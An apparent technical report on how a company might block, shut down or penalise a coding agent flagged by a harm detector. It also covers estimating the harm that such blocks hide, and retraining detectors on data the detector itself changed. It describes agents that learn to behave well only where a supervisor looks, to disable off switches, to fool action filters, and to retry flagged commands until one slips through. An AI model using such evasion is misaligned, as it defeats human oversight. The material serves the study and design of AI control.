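Some standard algorithms already meet this condition. Q-learning and Sarsa both maintain a table Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

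- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward plus the value of the next action that *actually occurs*.

If an operator forces a bad action, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the action before it. Q-learning doesn't, because its target uses the value of the best next action, even if a different one is forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a small example in which one option always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 but exposes the agent to interruptions. With γ = 0.5, the options are worth 1.8 and 2 if nobody interrupts. When the probability of interruption is at least 50%, the second is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it, while Q-learning still prefers it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

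The proofs require interruptions to fail sometimes, so that the agent can keep exploring. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, which the company lacks. If tampering earns a reward of 9, an agent that ignores interruptions when learning will learn to tamper, and the company must block the tampering indefinitely.

### Algorithms that adapt

Langlois and Everitt show that an agent's response to having its actions modified depends on its algorithm's objective. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, a corrected version of Sarsa, converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified any actions. Ordinary Sarsa, or Empirical Sarsa, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one, so it has an incentive to avoid states where it expects an intervention, for instance by hiding from oversight. Algorithms that maximize total reward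 share this incentive and also have an incentive to shape the policy itself so that it does not trigger the intervention.

They tested this in a world with a deliberately imperfect supervisor. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it lands in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality; exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The rewards in the last column follow from the rules, without discounting:

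| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (a reward maximizer) | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy, which adjusts a policy by trial and error on its total reward, produced an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, because the supervisor constantly catches them and can see that the reward is wrong. For the company, this would mean frequent flags that stay informative.

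Ignoring interventions has a drawback, however. In two small grid worlds, the algorithms that left their off switch alone drank a bottle of whisky that made their later actions erratic, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes choose case by case. If the log records the action before its modification, even Q-learning treats the modification as part of the world and learns to take it into account. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who tests the agent in other states.

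Developers usually train language models, including those used as coding agents, with policy-gradient methods, which make the outputs in high-reward episodes more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. If the company credits each episode's total reward to the commands the agent proposed, the detector becomes part of the environment, and training maximizes reward in the detector's presence, which is the objective behind the two-faced policy in the table. Toy worlds with a few states can't show how often a large model would find such a policy, but Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the trained filter on its actions.

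### Agents that depend on their shield

Shielding began with guarantees that a learned detector cannot offer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. One of their shields protects a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The shield acts on a precursor, and it never misses one as long as the model is right.

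Such a shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the agent's original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing that choice or giving it the reward of its safe replacement. A penalty does not guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy. With the replacement's reward, the best policy may well include unsafe actions, since the agent isn't penalized for choosing them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

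Their experiments did not clearly support adding penalties. In one grid world, the agent could submit three actions in order of preference, and the shield executed the first safe one. The version without penalties found the shortest path, while the versions with penalties settled on a worse one. In a driving simulation, the shielded agent learned faster without penalties and never crashed, whereas the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end.

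*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained behind a shield, without feedback about unsafe actions, did not learn the safety constraints. When the shield was removed, they committed more violations than agents trained without one.

A more recent experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a safety filter corrected any action that would have led to a collision. When they removed the filter, agents trained with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, collided in 98.3% of 300 test episodes. These agents also reached every goal, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only task success.

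Gadipudi and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The filter replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, so the learner gets a good outcome for all of them and overvalues them. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*, where a slightly unsafe action and a very unsafe one can earn the same reward. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to escape from one.

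The two causes need different remedies. When Gadipudi and colleagues switched to an algorithm that learns only from executed actions, collisions without the filter fell from 98.3% to 8%. But with sixteen of these robots in an arena, every episode still had a collision. They then generated artificial near-collision states, recorded the filter's output for each, and trained the robots to imitate those outputs. This reduced collisions to zero for teams of three and to 7% for teams of sixteen.

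The coding agent could train in the same way, on staged situations where tampering is tempting. But the robots' filter calculates distances from a known geometry, so its answers are close to correct by construction. If a detector misses a quarter or more of some kinds of harm, an agent trained with it would learn the detector's errors as well as its correct judgements.

Penalties can also make agents less dependent on a filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter during training with an extra reward term for staying safe, and reports that a humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues also applied the method to their teams. A single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but three robots with four obstacles collided in up to 67% and reached few goals. In a crowded arena every route passes close to something, so the reward term discouraged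 nearly all of them.

An agent's dependence on a safety filter does no damage if the filter is never removed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a filter, and given no other information about safety, eventually performs as well as any safe agent could. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation, blocks no more than necessary, and stays in place at deployment. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found in simulations and with a real drone that training with the filter improves performance because the controller learns to account for it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also considers it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, and its robots learn tactics that avoid needless overrides.

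The company's detector doesn't satisfy these conditions, since it misses 10% of harmful episodes and flags 1% of harmless ones. An agent that relies on the detector is unprotected in the harmful episodes it misses. The company can keep the detector running, but it should also test the agent in a sandbox with the detector disconnected to find out how much of the agent's good behaviour depends on it.

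### When the agent's weights no longer change

Rewards and penalties have no effect on an agent deployed with fixed weights. A block can influence its behavior only for the rest of the episode, unless the agent keeps notes for later episodes.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), which refines Langlois and Everitt's model, stresses that a decision can depend on the current state but not on the modification that follows. But a notice that the shield has blocked a command becomes part of the next state. The agent may respond by looking for a real fix or by trying to get the same result with a different command.

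An agent that retries can get past even a good detector. If the detector catches each attempt with probability 90%, independently of the others, at least one of five attempts gets through 41% of the time, and at least one of ten gets through 65% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If the agent repeats a flagged command, the detector will probably flag it again, while a varied series of attempts might succeed more often than these figures suggest. Shutdown prevents retries, so with a fixed agent it has an advantage that the reward calculation leaves out.

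The distinction holds only while the company keeps deployment logs out of training. If it trains the next version on sessions from this one, it faces every choice about rewards and credit again, and often makes them by default.

### Weighing the options

A false alarm is least disruptive under substitution. The agent loses a step and usually finds another way to do the job, though *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate shield can discard the best safe action. Under shutdown, the company's 98 false alarms a week leave 98 tasks unfinished.

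With a penalty, false alarms can also teach the agent to avoid legitimate tasks. If the detector flags safe work with probability f, that work earns about 2 under substitution, 2 − 2f under shutdown, and 2 − 7f under the penalty of 5. At the average false-alarm rate of 1%, the differences are trivial. But some tasks legitimately require changes to test files, and if the detector flags 30% of honest work on those, the penalty reduces its reward to −0.1, so the agent would do better to avoid them. A larger penalty makes this worse. Deterring the hard-coding route, where q is 25%, requires a penalty above 19, and at 19 honest work on these tasks already earns −4.3.

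The interventions also differ in how easily the company can undo them. It can switch off a shield in a minute, and it can rerun a task after a mistaken shutdown, unless the shutdown interrupted a change that can't be reversed. A penalty changes the agent's weights, so to undo it the company has to go back to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever else the agent has learned since. Blocks and shutdowns during training can also change the weights, as happened with the dependent robots.

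The formulas in the first table give the incentive to evade the detector. If the agent finds a variation that lowers q by ten percentage points, the harmful route gains 0.7 under substitution, 0.9 under shutdown and 1.4 under the penalty. The penalty therefore deters best while the detector works, but also creates the strongest incentive to evade it. This problem may never arise if the penalty is large enough to make the agent give up the harmful route early, because the agent then stops producing variations for training to reward. If harmful attempts persist, the penalty selects strongly for those that the detector misses.

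Markgraf and colleagues report that robots often learn better when the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction than when it is constant, because a proportional penalty distinguishes a near miss from a gross violation. For the coding agent, the penalty could be proportional to the detector's score. This would help an honest learner in the same way, but it would also reward small changes that make tampering look less suspicious, even when the score stays above the threshold.

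For a deployed agent with fixed weights, the company can reasonably start with blocking, and shut the episode down after a second flag or before any action it could not reverse. The company would not see what the blocked actions would have led to, but it would put little pressure on the agent to evade the detector. During training, the company has less reason to intervene if the agent works in a sandbox where broken patches never ship. It can let the detector run silently and reduce the payoff of 9 directly. If hidden tests reliably brought the reward for tampering below the reward for honest work, the agent would gain nothing by tampering, even at q = 0.

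## Estimating harm when interventions hide the outcomes

Blocking a flagged episode censors its outcome, which leaves the company with a *counterfactual* question: what would have happened without the block? Suppose the company connects the detector, every block works, and the agent behaves as it did in the silent week:

| | Episodes | End in harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent week, flagged | 278 | 180 | 65% |
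| Silent week, unflagged | 9,722 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Blocking week, flagged | 278 | 0 | 0% |
| Blocking week, unflagged | 9,722 | 20 | 0.2% |

In the blocking week's records, a flag looks like a sign of safety. Someone with only those records might conclude that the detector flags the agent's most careful work, and a detector retrained on them could learn the same thing (see the next section). The company can also no longer compute precision, because the recorded outcomes are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 278 of the flagged episodes being harmful.

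Labelling the blocked attempts reduces the uncertainty about how much harm they would have caused but doesn't remove it, because some would have failed anyway, as most tampering attempts did in Jiang and colleagues' training data.

### Selective labels

Courts have the same problem. A judge who decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail has to predict what the defendant would do if released, and the prediction can be checked only if the defendant is released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named the problem after the data, which are selectively labelled because earlier decisions determined which outcomes were observed.

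In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City to predict who would fail to appear in court. They could easily check whether judges had been too lenient. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Checking whether judges had been too strict was much harder, since nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have appeared if released.

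D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a company that made very small loans. The company could tell from its records whether an algorithm was right to reject a borrower whom a loan officer had accepted, but not whether it was right to accept one whom the officer had rejected. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, discusses the same problem at the payments firm Stripe, whose model blocks transactions that look fraudulent. In a later version of the talk, which InfoQ transcribed, the model blocks every payment that scores above 50, and a shop complains that it is losing good customers. To judge whether a threshold of 70 would be better, Stripe would need to know which payments scoring between 50 and 70 were fraudulent, but the model has blocked all of them.

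Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records show what happens when defendants are released whom a strict judge would have jailed. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate that jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3%. *The Selective Labels Problem* develops a general method, called *contraction*, that uses such differences between judges.

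The company has one detector with one threshold, so it has no equivalent of a lenient judge to learn from. It could create one by applying a higher threshold to a random half of its episodes, but that would reveal outcomes only for episodes that score between the two thresholds.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, including releasing some people whom judges had jailed. They estimated those people's outcomes from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. On this estimate, the algorithm could cut crime by 24.7% while releasing as many people as the judges did. The calculation assumes that judges did not act on relevant information missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Kleinberg and colleagues call this assumption strong, but based on several checks, they think the resulting bias is not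 very large.

### Positivity

The company's difficulty is that the detector blocks every episode above its threshold, whereas judges treat similar defendants differently. Hidden information is not a problem unless a person reviews the flags before the block, because the detector decides from recorded inputs alone.

Estimating the effect of an intervention normally requires *positivity*, also called overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of going without the intervention and some chance of receiving it. To learn what flagged episodes would have led to, the company needs the no-intervention half of this. With W = 0 for an episode without an intervention, it must have, at every score s,

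**P(W = 0 | score = s) > 0**

Above the threshold, this probability is zero. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2021) makes the same point about medical risk scores. Once doctors receive the score for every patient, nobody can observe what would have happened without the scores.

Collecting more logs does not show whether blocking prevented harm. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, consider predictions that influence the outcome they predict. They prove that if a fixed rule computes each prediction from a case's features, the data cannot in general separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. An explanation in which the prediction has no effect fits the data equally well. In the company's case, the log would show no harm among the flagged episodes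 whether blocking prevented 278 broken patches or the episodes were harmless anyway, and a year of logs would not distinguish these explanations any better than a week of logs.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels, even when the records contain everything relevant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives single estimates only by assuming strict overlap and that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome itself. When decision-makers act on unrecorded information, it gives ranges for certain measures of error.

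A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. D'Amour explains that when analysts compare an untried system with the one in use, the width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept. Suppose the company considers a more lenient detector that would let through 40 of the 278 blocked episodes. The change would add between 0 and 40 broken patches a week. If the company could tolerate 40 more, it needs no further study.

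### Letting a random share of flags continue

Letting some flags pass without a block restores positivity. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that randomness in the predictions makes it possible to measure the effect of every prediction that a case had some chance of receiving. Manapat recommends adding randomness to a live system for this reason, and Schuler and colleagues describe an ideal trial that suppresses alerts in the control group.

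The company can do this without shipping broken code. When the detector first flags an episode, the company randomly chooses whether to block it or let it continue in a sealed copy of the working environment, from which nothing reaches customers. That choice has to apply to the whole episode, because if later flags still led to blocks, the company would be measuring the effect of skipping only the first block.

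If 28 of the 278 flagged episodes continue and 18 of those prove harmful, the estimated precision is 18/28, or 64%. Its standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 28), or about 9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 82%. Applying the estimate and its interval to all 278 flags gives about 179 harmful episodes, with a range of roughly 130 to 230.

All of these count as prevented, because no blocked episode ended in harm. If some agents had responded to the block by hard-coding the outputs, the company would have to subtract that harm:

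**Harm prevented = flags × (harm rate without a block − harm rate after a block)**

Here that is 278 × (18/28 − 0/250).

The interval is so wide that a fall in precision from 65% to 50% could easily go unnoticed in one week. Four weeks at the same rate would give 112 episodes and narrow the interval to about 9 points either way, if neither the agent nor the detector changed in that time.

The general method is *inverse weighting*. If flagged episode i had probability pᵢ of continuing, and Yᵢ is 1 if it proved harmful and 0 if not, then

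**Estimated harm behind the flags = Σ Yᵢ / pᵢ**

where the sum covers the episodes that continued. With one probability of about 10%, each harmful episode in the replica stands for about ten flagged ones, and the weights only scale up the total. They matter more when the probabilities differ. The company might be warier of its highest-scoring flags and let fewer of them continue:

| Flags | Number | Continue | Prove harmful | Each stands for | Estimated harmful |
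|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 200 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Lower scores | 78 | 26 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 278 | 36 | 15 | | 181 |

The weights raise the company's precision estimate from 42% (15 harmful episodes out of 36) to 65%. They also make the estimate noisier, because one more or one fewer harmful episode among the ten high-scoring ones changes the weighted total by 20.

That problem gets worse as a probability approaches zero. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, argue against relying on inverse weights in hospitals partly for this reason. They also point out that a hospital has to estimate the probability that a patient goes untreated, which shifts as doctors' trust in an algorithm changes. The company sets its own probabilities, so it only has to record the one that applied to each episode.

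*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of the question of how many flagged cases to let continue. In its setting, a random group of patients goes without a risk score so that researchers can fit the next version to them. A small group makes the new score inaccurate for everyone, while a large one leaves many patients without its benefit. Under the paper's assumptions, a well-chosen group size keeps the combined loss proportional to N^(2/3) for a population of N. The loss per person therefore falls as the population grows, and is about half as large in a population eight times the size.

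The company loses less than a hospital does when it lets a flag pass without intervening. It pays for computing time and for someone to check the result. It must also keep these episodes out of training, or the agent will receive the full reward for tampering whenever it is placed in the replica.

### Replaying stored states

With software, the company can block an episode and still observe how it might have continued. It can save the session at the moment of the flag, block the original, and let a copy continue in the replica, either straight away or months later. D'Amour notes that nobody can go back to a past case and see how a loan officer would have decided it under different conditions. But the company can restart an agent from the same state, once with a block and once without, to estimate both outcomes for one episode.

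The saved state has to include the files, the conversation so far, the responses from tools and the exact version of the model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so runs from the same state will differ. If seven out of ten runs end in a broken patch, the chance of harm from that state is about 70%. Extra runs make this figure more accurate, but they can't replace more states, because 280 runs from 28 states still cover only 28 flags.

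The main weakness of replay is that the saved state doesn't include everything the agent relied on. By the time of the replay, a login may have expired or a web page the agent consulted may have changed. The replay then measures what the agent does when its tools fail.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A company that can't let any flagged episodes continue can still learn something by comparing episodes that score just above and just below the detector's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an episode that scores 0.499 is probably much like one that scores 0.501, but the detector blocks only the second. This comparison is called a *regression discontinuity design*. Hospitals provide one of its clearest applications, and also the best-documented parallel to a detector that triggers interventions.

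Stanford Hospital uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model that scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using 31 clinical measures. From January 2021, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, first in one general ward and later in three more. They were to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive steps, but no particular treatment was required.

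Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients on these wards, of whom 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold of 65. They fitted a line to the rate of bad outcomes on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the lines at that point. A bad outcome meant a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The alert lowered the rate by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

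Two checks support the result. Gallo and colleagues ran the same analysis on patients whose scores the model had computed without alerting staff, and found no significant gap (an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1). Patients on either side of the threshold were also similar in age and in other illnesses. But the estimate is fragile, because its interval includes zero once the comparison extends more than 9 points from the threshold. Deaths fell by 0.4 points (with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6), and the study was too small to rule out a clear fall. A clear fall would have strengthened the case, because staff received the alerts and also made the decisions about calls and transfers.

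The result also applies only to patients at the threshold, which is a serious limitation for the coding agent. Suppose 40 unflagged episodes score just below the threshold and 12 of them ship broken code, while the blocked episodes just above it ship none. Blocking prevents harm in about 30% of episodes at the threshold. If the company applied this rate to all 278 flags, it would estimate 83 prevented harms, less than half the true number, because episodes with higher scores would more often have caused harm. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that extending the result to other scores requires the further assumption that the prediction changes the outcome by the same amount regardless of the case's features. A working detector violates this assumption because blocking prevents more harm among episodes with higher scores.

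The comparison also fails if something pushes scores to one side of the threshold. Gallo and colleagues tested for an unusual number of patients just above or below 65 and found none, as one would expect of a score that combines so many measurements. But if an agent has trained against the detector, its harmful episodes may pile up just below the threshold, and they would then no longer be comparable with those just above. Such a pile-up would also be a reason to suspect evasion.

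### Weaker comparisons in hospitals

Simpler comparisons in other hospital studies can mislead. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one study, the in-hospital death rate was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, considers this comparison at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or when more staff are on duty, and both could affect survival regardless of the alert.

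Comparing the periods before and after an alert goes live has a different weakness, because other changes between the two periods can also affect outcomes. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* discusses a hospital group that ran its alert silently for ten months and then, after a two-month changeover, acted on it for another ten. Deaths fell both among the patients the alert flagged and among those it didn't, so staff training or greater attention to deteriorating patients may explain some or all of the improvement.

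A company that compares a week of blocking with its silent baseline takes the same risk. It should at least check whether harm also changed in unflagged episodes, though evasion can affect that figure too. Randomisation removes most of these doubts. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites a trial of the CONCERN early-warning system that randomised groups of patients instead of individuals and found 35.6% fewer deaths. This is a very large effect, and the trial result had not yet been peer reviewed when the paper cited it.

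### Modelling the missing outcomes

The easiest approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from data the company already has. The company could multiply the 65% precision from the silent week by this week's 278 flags. That gives about 180 harms, but 278 flags would give the same estimate even if the agent had changed completely since the silent week.

A more careful model would predict harm from the details of each episode. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) treats blocked payments like unanswered surveys. Pollsters estimate the missing answers from similar people who responded, and a payments firm can estimate fraud among blocked transactions from similar ones that went through. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists other common shortcuts, such as substituting a related outcome that is available for everyone.

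With a fixed threshold, however, no unflagged episode has the same score as a flagged one. Suppose the harm rate among unflagged episodes rises from 1% at a score of 0.2 to 30% just below 0.5. A straight line through these points and a curve that levels off would give very different rates at 0.9, and the company has no unflagged episodes at that score to show which is more accurate.

The company could also use the harm that occurred despite blocks to estimate the harm that would have occurred without them. If ρ is again the risk of harm with the intervention divided by the risk without it, the estimate is the harm after blocks divided by ρ. With 18 broken patches after blocks, the company would estimate 180 harmful episodes if ρ = 0.1, but only 90 if ρ = 0.2. The estimate depends heavily on ρ, which the company would have to measure in an experiment. If every block works, the harm after blocks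 and ρ are both zero, so the estimate is undefined.

Feng and colleagues take a more modest approach that avoids estimating the missing outcomes. They look for changes over time in how often untreated patients with the same predicted risk deteriorate. Suppose that 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% deteriorate, because doctors pick out the sicker ones for treatment. If that figure later rises to 27%, the rise of 7 points applies to all patients with that score, as long as the gap between untreated patients and all patients, whatever its size, stays constant.

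The company can use this method for scores below its threshold, where it still observes the outcome of every episode. An increase in harm among episodes that score 0.3 to 0.5 would suggest that the detector is becoming less reliable, possibly before the flag rate changes. The method doesn't work above the threshold because the company intervenes in every episode there.

### When a flag must not pass

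Letting flags through in the real setting means allowing some harm that the company could have stopped. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept this for risk scores, and argue that it is often unethical not to hold patients out, because without a holdout group the score gradually becomes less accurate for everyone, while having one limits the harm to a few. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group would receive the best care available without the score.

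The argument relies on adding up losses, so it holds only if no single case is catastrophic. It would not justify letting an agent delete a customer's database to find out whether it would. The law can also rule out randomisation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random to see who repays.

If some flagged actions are too dangerous to continue even in a replica, the company can estimate a range for the number of harmful episodes. Suppose this applies to 30 of the 278 flagged episodes, perhaps because the agent appears to be looking for a way out of its environment. The company lets 25 of the other 248 continue, and 15 prove harmful, which suggests that about 149 of the 248 would be harmful. Depending on how many of the 30 would also be harmful, the total is between 149 and 179, before allowing for sampling error. Avoiding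 the danger of running the 30 justifies the wider range.

### How far a replica can stand in

All the replica estimates assume that an episode ends in the replica as it would have at work. D'Amour states a similar assumption for loans and bail, that the outcome may depend on the decision but not on how someone reached it or on the decisions in other cases. The replica assumption can fail in several ways. The agent may notice missing customers or an implausible clock and behave better or worse than usual. The replica may lack a colleague who would have caught the bug in the real project. And if the agent keeps notes between episodes, a block in one may change what it does in the next, in the replica or outside it.

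If the company saved the states of the 278 episodes flagged during the silent week, it can check the replica by replaying them there with the same version of the agent. It knows how all of them ended, and 180 were harmful. If about 180 are harmful again in the replica, the replica is probably good enough for this purpose. If only 135 are, the replica understates harm by a quarter, and the company should scale up its later estimates by a third. That correction will stop working if a newer agent is better at telling the replica from real work.

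## Retraining a detector on data its own interventions have changed

The company has to retrain its detector when the agent, its tools or its tasks change. Last week's records, the obvious data to use, are misleading if the detector blocked episodes that week.

Take the 278 episodes that the detector flags each week, and assume for simplicity that they all look alike to it. Treat its score as an estimated chance of harm, with a block above 50%. In the silent week, 65% of these episodes ended in harm, so the first detector scores them at 65% and blocks them. None of them does harm that week. A detector trained on that week's outcomes scores them at 0% and lets them through, so 180 broken patches ship, and the detector after that learns 65% again:

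| Week | Score for these episodes | What happens to them | Harmful outcomes in all 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | They finish | 200 |
| 2 | 65% | Blocked | 20 |
| 3 | 0% | They finish | 200 |
| 4 | 65% | Blocked | 20 |

The agent behaves the same way throughout. From week 2 on, there are an average of 110 harmful episodes a week, compared with 20 if the company had kept the first detector.

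### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. In their example, a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because its model predicts default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. When a detector's high score triggers a block, the prediction instead makes harm less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a self-negating loop and warn that a model retrained on the resulting good outcomes will underestimate the risk.

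In the formal version, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. A single data point z is an episode's features together with its outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicted it. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

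**PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)**

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Retraining deals with only the first of these, because it takes the data from the current model θₜ as given:

**θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)**

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

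A biased coin shows the difference between the stable model and the optimal one. The coin has a feature X that is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so part of the bias comes from the prediction. With squared error as the loss, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the true probability is 77%. Although the optimal model overestimates the bias, its average loss is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme predictions make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

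"Optimal" refers to prediction error, but the company cares about broken patches. A detector could have a very low performative risk and still let through harm that it predicts perfectly.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

**ε < γ/β**

The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the resulting distributions differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The other two symbols describe the loss, which curves upwards by at least γ around its minimum and whose slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

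Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Convergence slows as the factor approaches 1, as *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also notes. At 0.95, the same reduction could take 135 rounds, or more than two and a half years of weekly retraining.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. If they all hold and the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. Retraining therefore gives nearly the best predictions if the data change only slightly when the model changes.

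The company's detector does not meet the condition, because it has a threshold. Raising the score from 49% to 51% changes the outcome of all 278 episodes, but raising it from 51% to 90% changes nothing. No finite ε bounds such a jump. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example in which the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, as in the company's table. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common when people act on a thresholded prediction.

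*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that a random mixture of models can be stable even if no single model is. The company's mixture would score the 278 episodes just above 50% about 23% of the time and just below 50% the rest of the time. Blocking 23% of the episodes lowers their rate of harm from 65% to 50%, so retraining would not change the score. But 139 of the 180 harmful episodes would get through every week, more than the alternating detectors let through on average.

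### Replacing a score that is still doing its work

Liley and colleagues describe the error in causal terms. Let Y be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if not, and let X be what the detector observes. The first score, ρ₀, comes from data without interventions, so it estimates

**E[Y | X]**

The company then acts on ρ₀ and fits a second score, ρ₁, to the new outcomes. This one estimates

**E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]**

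where "do" means that somebody computed the old score and passed it on to whoever acts on it. The second estimate may be perfectly accurate, but only for a world in which the old score remains in use. When the company replaces ρ₀ with ρ₁, it removes the interventions that made the low estimates true. Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination: if a high assessed risk leads most people to get vaccinated, the next assessment shows a low risk and could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

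If the company repeats this replacement, which they call *naive updating*, each score depends on the one before:

**ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁)**

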